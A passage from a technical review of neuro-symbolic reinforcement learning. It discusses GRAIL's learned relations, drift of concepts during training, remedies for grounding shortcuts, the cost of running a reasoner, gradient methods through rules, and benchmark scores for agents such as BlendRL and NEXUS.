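| ordinary network | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| rules with relations written by experts | 3,683 | 983 | not tested |
| rules with GPT-4o's relations, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| rules with Claude's relations, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| learned relations, no alignment signal | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
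| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

GRAIL's learned relations came close to the experts' in both games where the two were compared. GRAIL also changed the language models' versions in sensible ways. In Skiing, the version guided by Claude learned a "left of the flag" relation that is active mainly before the player reaches the flag, when the player has to steer. But the alignment signal made a large difference only in Kangaroo. In the other two games, the agent without it scored between the two versions of GRAIL.

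Rößler (2025) offers an explanation in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis behind GRAIL. Kangaroo has three ladders, and the rule "go up if on a ladder" applies if the relation holds for any of them. Suppose going up is rewarded when the ladders are at distances (0, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 50) from the player. The player is on the ladder at (0, 0), but the reward is equally consistent with "on" meaning either of the other distances. Training then mostly strengthens whichever meaning already has the highest value, even if it is wrong.

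Other states can rule out wrong meanings of "on". If the agent learns from one state that (0, 100) does not count as "on", and from another that (100, 50) does not, only (0, 0) is left. Kangaroo's fixed layout provides few such states. Without the alignment signal, the agents learned relations more like "on the ladder two floors above". They could still reach the child from the top floor, and in one run from the middle floor, but they failed elsewhere. Seaquest's divers appear in changing numbers and places, which may be why its agents learned mostly suitable relations without the signal.

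*GRAIL* justifies the alignment signal by a different risk, that an agent could swap "left" and "right". The fixed rules already discourage this swap, because an agent that goes right when it is to the right of a ladder walks away from it. The failures in Kangaroo came from choosing the wrong ladder.

In a second stage, the enemies returned and an ordinary neural policy ran alongside the rules. A blending module set how much control the policy and the rules each had.

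| Agent | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: child reached, per game | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: all six divers rescued, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| experts' relations | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

*GRAIL* credits the learned concepts with the rescues in Seaquest, but Rößler is rightly more sceptical. The blending module gave the neural policy most of the control and reduced the weight of the logical rules almost to zero, so the rules probably contributed little to the rescues. The first stage therefore provides much better evidence about the learned relations than the second does.

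### How much of the meaning the agent learned

In Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence's *Review of GRAIL*, an anonymous reviewer recommends a major revision and disputes the claim that the agent grounds its concepts autonomously. The reviewer would prefer to call the process calibration, because the agent learns where "left of" should apply in a particular game (the predicate's extension) but is given the predicate's identity. People chose the list of predicates, and a language model wrote the rules that give each predicate its role and supplied the meaning that the alignment signal pulls it towards.

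The objection is largely right, and *GRAIL* acknowledges that the predicates, rules and object detection come from outside. The review comes with no reply from GRAIL's developers. The reviewer also points out that the test without the alignment signal kept all the rules. It therefore measured only what the signal added, not the language model's overall contribution.

The reviewer's evidence is weaker on one point, because the large performance gap the review cites without the alignment signal exists only in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, the rules and the reward were enough without that signal. Even there, "left of" got its meaning from its place in the rule for going right. If someone renamed the predicate to "blue" everywhere, the agent would learn the same relation under that name.

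The reviewer proposes shuffling the language model's programs, for example by pairing "left of" with the program for "right of", and retraining the agent. If the agent recovered the original relations, they would have to come mainly from the rules and the reward. If it did not, the language model's definitions would matter more than the claim of autonomy suggests.

### Meanings that change during training

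A symbol can keep its name while further training changes what it responds to. GRAIL's blending module used a relation called "close by monkey" to decide when the neural policy should take over. The language models' versions of this relation required the monkey to be on the player's floor, which makes sense because a monkey on another floor cannot attack. Rößler found that the trained relation was also active for monkeys one floor above. The agent had learned to wait at the right-hand edge for monkeys to climb down and punch them for points. The broader relation kept the neural policy in control while the agent waited.

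The same thing happened to "close by enemy" in Seaquest. *GRAIL* presents the wider relation as a sensible adaptation to enemies that enter from the sides, but Rößler's thesis notes that it covers almost the whole screen and keeps the neural policy active even when an enemy is far away. If the relation is true nearly everywhere, an overseer can learn very little from it about whether an enemy is close.

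A relation's distance from its original definition doesn't show whether it has been usefully refined or has drifted in this way. In Kangaroo's first stage, the agents reached the child more often as their relations moved away from the language model's versions. Telling refinement from drift requires checking the relation against cases where the correct answer is known.

GRAIL's developers froze the relations used in the action rules before the second stage, so that short-term rewards could not distort them. Freezing also preserves any bad groundings and prevents useful adaptation, but retraining can make a bad grounding worse. Marconato and colleagues consider a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights and then learns a new rule about stop signs. Since all three require it to stop, it may come to treat stop signs as red lights too.

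This is a particular problem for the four-step proposal because its last step can change the network from which the first step read the concepts. Suppose researchers fit a probe for "pit" and use its output to shape the agent's rewards. Further training may change the activations that the probe reads, so the unchanged probe could become inaccurate. Researchers would have to retest it on labelled situations after each round of training, or freeze the layers it reads.

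### What the remedies rule out

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. One labelled picture of a gem prevents the swap with the pickaxe, and four labelled patches would reduce SymDQN's 120 assignments to one. This works only if the network recognises each object separately and keeps the objects distinct. A network that processes the whole picture at once can fit all the labels and still be wrong about unlabelled combinations. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. In the driving benchmark that Marconato and colleagues discuss, labels did not prevent every shortcut.

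Training on several tasks that share concepts leaves only the meanings that fit all of them. Adding the task "collect the gem before the pickaxe" would rule out the swap, but adding "collect both and return to the start" would not, because it treats the two items alike.

Such symmetries are easy to miss. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They state that also training it on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. But a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets the same sum and product. A designer should therefore use a program to count the remaining shortcuts instead of relying on intuition.

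Changing the situation can separate meanings that usually go together. A version of Kangaroo with a single ladder would remove the confusion over which ladder the player is on, just as hiding the opponent in Pong revealed that agents were not following the ball. But varied situations cannot help if the task treats two concepts alike. The car could train on every combination of pedestrians and red lights and still confuse them. In that case, the designer has to check the symbol directly, for example by placing only a gem in the level and seeing which symbol becomes active. The simulator records which object was placed, so nobody has to label it by hand, but the check covers only the distinctions that someone has thought of.

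Intervening on the activations can show that the symbol "gem collected" affects where the agent goes, but not that the symbol responds to gems rather than pickaxes.

If the ambiguity remains, the system can at least represent it. The bears method trains several concept networks that all give the right answers, and encourages them to ground their concepts differently. Averaging their outputs gives high uncertainty for concepts that the networks ground differently and low uncertainty for the rest. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. For the gem and the pickaxe, about half the networks might use one grounding and half the other, so the average would assign each item about a 50% chance of being the gem. A single network would typically be very confident, even if it had swapped the names.

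Either the first item is the gem and the second the pickaxe, or the reverse. A program that treats the items as independent assigns a 25% chance to both being gems, which is impossible under either grounding. The probabilistic shields described earlier would make this mistake unless their rules linked the identities of the two items.

Averaging does not correct any grounding, and if all the networks have learned the same wrong one, it does not reveal the error. But it can show which concepts would be most useful to label. In experiments with classifiers, asking people to label the concepts with the highest uncertainty under bears corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single network's uncertainty.

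## What a reasoner costs in speed and performance

An agent may take ten million steps in training. If a program calls a reasoner at every step and the calls run one after another, they add about 28 hours at 10 milliseconds per call, or just under 3 hours at 1 millisecond. In the longest runs in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a plain DQN took 2 hours 46 minutes for ten million steps, or about 1 millisecond per step. Calling a 10-millisecond reasoner at every step would have made that training about eleven times as long.

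The reasoner in that work was much faster. It added 8 minutes to the ten million steps, about 0.05 milliseconds each, and no more than 5% to the training time on any task. But it had little to compute. The DoorKey policy has three rules, which concern only the objects in view, and the simulator supplies the facts. The rules also form a logic program, so the reasoner never has to consider unnamed objects, which a description-logic reasoner must. The literature search did not properly cover timings of description-logic reasoners during training, so the figures of 1 and 10 milliseconds are only illustrative.

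### Making the calls cheaper

Researchers usually train on many copies of a game at once. With 100 copies and a reasoner for each, the 28 hours drop to 17 minutes, if the hardware can hold them all. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, found that memory limited the number of copies. An older reasoner stored a table entry for every pairing of a rule instance and a fact, so a 40-gigabyte graphics card could hold at most 100 copies of the game Seaquest. They ran more than 500 by switching to a graph that stores only the links between rules and the facts those rules use.

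*Caching* means storing each answer and looking it up when the same facts recur. In DoorKey, the facts about keys and doors change only when the agent picks something up, opens a door or sees something new. If 95% of the calls become lookups, the time falls from 28 hours to about 1.4. The answers stay exact as long as the ontology does not change. Caching works badly when the facts carry probabilities, because 0.81 and 0.82 count as different inputs, and rounding them makes the answers approximate. It also works less well when the agent keeps a growing record of past observations, since the same record rarely recurs.

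*Compiling* the rules does some of the work before training. With N objects, a rule with v variables has Nᵛ instances, so three variables and ten objects give 1,000 instances. A program can list them once if it is given the objects in advance. It can also turn all the rules into a circuit, as Lazzari and colleagues did with an ontology. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that evaluating a circuit is fast relative to its size, but that the size can grow exponentially with the rules.

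*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) reports that one compiled method learned to add four-digit numbers from images of handwritten digits but ran out of time on fifteen-digit numbers. Another compiled method handled 4 × 4 Sudoku grids but not 9 × 9 grids. A different exact method finished training on the fifteen-digit sums in two minutes by passing information from digit to digit, so the obstacle was the compilation rather than the problem itself.

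A designer can also restrict the logic, for example to EL. Reasoning in EL takes polynomial time, but EL cannot express the argument that locates the pit in (3,1). Some algorithms gradually narrow upper and lower bounds on a probability, so a shield that uses one can stop reasoning as soon as the upper bound on the probability of danger falls below the shield's limit.

### Training a network through rules

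A shield, a shaped reward or an extra input uses only the reasoner's answers. The network learns from their effects, as it does from the rest of its environment. It is harder to use the rules to correct the network's own symbols, such as its pattern for "draught".

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result. Suppose the network gives "draught in (2,1)" a value of 0.70, and the program treats anything above 0.5 as a fact. A small change in a weight raises the value to 0.71. The reasoner receives the same fact and returns the same answer, so the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5 the answer jumps, so the gradient is undefined. In both cases, gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weight.

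One substitute is fuzzy truth values, which SymDQN used in its training loss. BlendRL also computes "and" as a product, and it computes "or" as

$$\mathrm{softor}^{\gamma}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i} \exp(x_i/\gamma)$$

which is close to the largest input when γ is small. *Learning from Less* (2025) uses a similar formula in a symbolic planner that guides deep reinforcement learning. These operations change what the rules mean. With γ at 0.1, an "or" of two completely false statements has the value 0.07, and an "or" of two completely true ones has 1.07. If A has the value 0.9, "A and A" has 0.81, although it says no more than A. A designer who rewrites a rule in a logically equivalent form may therefore change what the network learns.

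Other systems, including the one in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024), interpret the network's outputs as probabilities. Each rule is strictly true or false in every possible situation, and the only uncertainty is about which situation holds. If a draught in (2,1) has probability a, and still air in (1,2) independently has probability b, then the pit in (3,1) follows with probability ab. Raising a by 0.01 raises this probability by 0.01b, which gives the network a gradient. Repeating a fact doesn't change the probability.

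This preserves the meaning of the rules but can take far more computation. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that even approximating such gradients is intractable in general, though it becomes tractable during training. In their experiments, existing biased approximations performed poorly even on problems small enough to solve exactly. However, Marra and colleagues point out that only some models assume independence, while others let symbols depend on each other.

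A third method leaves the reasoner untouched. The program draws definite symbols z from the network's probabilities, asks the reasoner whether they satisfy the rule, and makes the successful draws more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{rule holds}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here r(z) is 1 if the symbols satisfy the rule and 0 if not. Policy-gradient algorithms use the same estimate for actions. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If 20 yes-or-no symbols all have to be right and the network is guessing, about one draw in a million succeeds, and the others contribute nothing to the estimate.

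Seibt and colleagues avoid differentiating the reasoner by using its output as training targets for the network. Suppose the network gives a door a 40% chance of being red and a key a 70% chance, and each is otherwise blue. The key then opens the door, so their colours must match. Both are red with probability 0.28 and both blue with probability 0.18, so the corrected chance of red is 0.28/0.46, or 61%. The network is then trained towards 61% for both objects.

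They proved that this method gives the same gradient as differentiating through the rules, as long as the reasoner's probabilities are exact. On sums of 100-digit numbers, the method cut training from 36 minutes to 9 and peak memory from 91 gigabytes to 36, although both versions got only about a tenth of the sums right. The tests used image puzzles with known answers. For a policy, the answers would have to come from a simulator or events such as a door opening.

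### Scores with and without rules

BlendRL mixes the action probabilities of a neural policy with those of a rule-based one. In 2024 it scored 12,619 in the Atari game Kangaroo, compared with 790 for a neural agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In Seaquest it scored 4,204 against 837, and in Donkey Kong 3,541 against 2,080. Shindo and colleagues trained BlendRL for 20 million steps and used an existing tool to extract the objects. They also modified two of the games, for instance by repeating the first stage.

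*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) has the newest comparison. Its agent, NEXUS, has a separate neural network for each skill, such as rescuing divers, and each skill has its own reward. At every step, a chooser picks the skill to use. The chooser can be another network, a short list of rules, or rules that narrow the options for a network. The researchers trained the agents on the ordinary games, then tested them on those games and on versions without enemies or other threats. The table gives average scores.

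| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest without threats | Kangaroo | Kangaroo without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| PQN (a fast variant of DQN) | 1,361 | 0 | 950 | 339 |
| NEXUS, neural chooser | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 | 551 |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 449 |
| NEXUS, rules and network | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 | 675 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 1,944 |

The BlendRL score that Emunds and colleagues report for Kangaroo is less than a sixth of the original figure. They used a different implementation of the games, so the lower score does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that scores from different papers are not comparable. Scores also varied widely between runs. BlendRL's score of 24,756, for example, has a standard deviation of 29,438.

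In ordinary Seaquest, the three versions of NEXUS scored about the same, so their lead over PQN probably came from the separate skills and rewards rather than the rules. When the enemies disappeared, the rules helped because they sent the agent to rescue divers whenever no enemy was near, while the neural chooser scored nothing. In Kangaroo, the rules lowered the average score but took the agent further towards the child it has to rescue (84% of the level, compared with 71%).

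*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* shows that the same rules can help or hurt depending on how training uses them. One version raises the probability of recommended actions, then gradually phases out this boost. In a 16 × 16 DoorKey grid with four keys, only this version came close to the best possible return. The other version, which adds a term to the training loss, finished highest on the harder office-delivery tasks but did worse than plain PPO in a task where the agent has to touch moving balls in a set order. A strong penalty that never faded often suppressed exploration.

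All these environments are small, and none of the agents had to discover its symbols. In the grids, the designers chose the predicates and the simulator supplied the facts. NEXUS received the objects and their positions directly. Emunds and colleagues also tested Seaquest with noise and missed detections. Every method performed much worse when they added these only after training, but NEXUS lost little performance if it had also trained with the noise.

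### The dispute over ability

Critics of agents with built-in symbolic structure argue that loose structure leaves most decisions to the network, so the symbols explain little, while strict structure excludes the solutions that make deep learning powerful. Both problems have occurred in Seaquest. In GRAIL's second stage, the neural policy came to dominate and the rules had little effect. NUDGE, which acts only by rules, scored 64 in the tests of Shindo and colleagues, compared with 216 for random play.

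Some advocates reply that agents should learn the structure instead of getting it from a designer. GRAIL partly supports this, since its learned relations did about as well as the experts'. But its "close by enemy" relation drifted, which shows that learned structure can lose the clarity it was meant to provide.

Others accept some loss of performance in return for transparency. How much they lose depends on which part of the agent is symbolic. NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions, while the NEXUS chooser needs only four rules and four conditions because it picks skills rather than single movements. Its rules therefore explain why the submarine surfaces but not how it steers around a shark on the way. In the grid, an agent using a skill called "go to the goal" could walk into a pit without breaking any rule about which skill to use.

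The NEXUS results in Seaquest are evidence against the dilemma, because the rules greatly changed the agent's behaviour without lowering its ordinary score. However, these results are only weak evidence about larger systems. Marra and colleagues observe that developers of such systems already connect the strongest language models to solvers and proof checkers, which extend what the models can do. A network that calls a reasoner as a tool is not constrained by it, but the network's own concepts remain as hard to interpret as before.

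### Language models as authors of axioms

Writing axioms takes expert time, but language models can now do part of the work. For BlendRL, GPT-4o turned English instructions into rules, though the instructions already contained the strategy, such as going right when the ladder is to the right. It produced the intended rules in all ten trials for each game when the prompt included five example rules, but never did without examples. These results measure how well a 2024 model knew one notation, and newer models would probably need less help. For NEXUS, GPT-4o also proposed skills, rewards and rules from the games' manuals. Emunds and colleagues kept most of the structure but set the distance thresholds, reordered priorities and rebalanced the rewards by hand.

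Errors in such material are easy to miss. In one example in the BlendRL prompt, the English instruction is to go right when the player is to the left of the door, but the rule beside it tests whether the player is to the right. In the paper's printed code, GPT-4o's function for "close by" returns a higher value the further away the object is. A reasoner would accept both the rule and the function because they are well formed.

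Mistakes matter less when language models write proofs, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Marra and colleagues name two prominent examples, AlphaProof for olympiad-level mathematics and agents that combine language models with the proof checker Lean. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification, which proves that code meets a specification, into the mainstream. Mistakes in derivations from an ontology can be caught in the same way. But an axiom is a premise, and a proof checker cannot establish that it is true of the task. In a game, a program can test axioms against the simulator, and a language model could easily write many such tests.

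Proofs about code relate an exact program to an exact specification, so they do not settle whether a learned concept is correctly grounded. Proving that a policy's "openable door" pattern is grounded would require an exact definition of an openable door in terms of the network's inputs. In a small grid, the simulator's code provides that definition, and a proof could in principle cover every reachable state, but nobody has such a definition for camera images.

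A specification that mentions only the symbols is not enough to show that a network reads its inputs correctly. Marra and colleagues describe a network that must read three handwritten digits, supervised only by the rule that the first two add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always obeys this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0, and a proof that it does would be valid.
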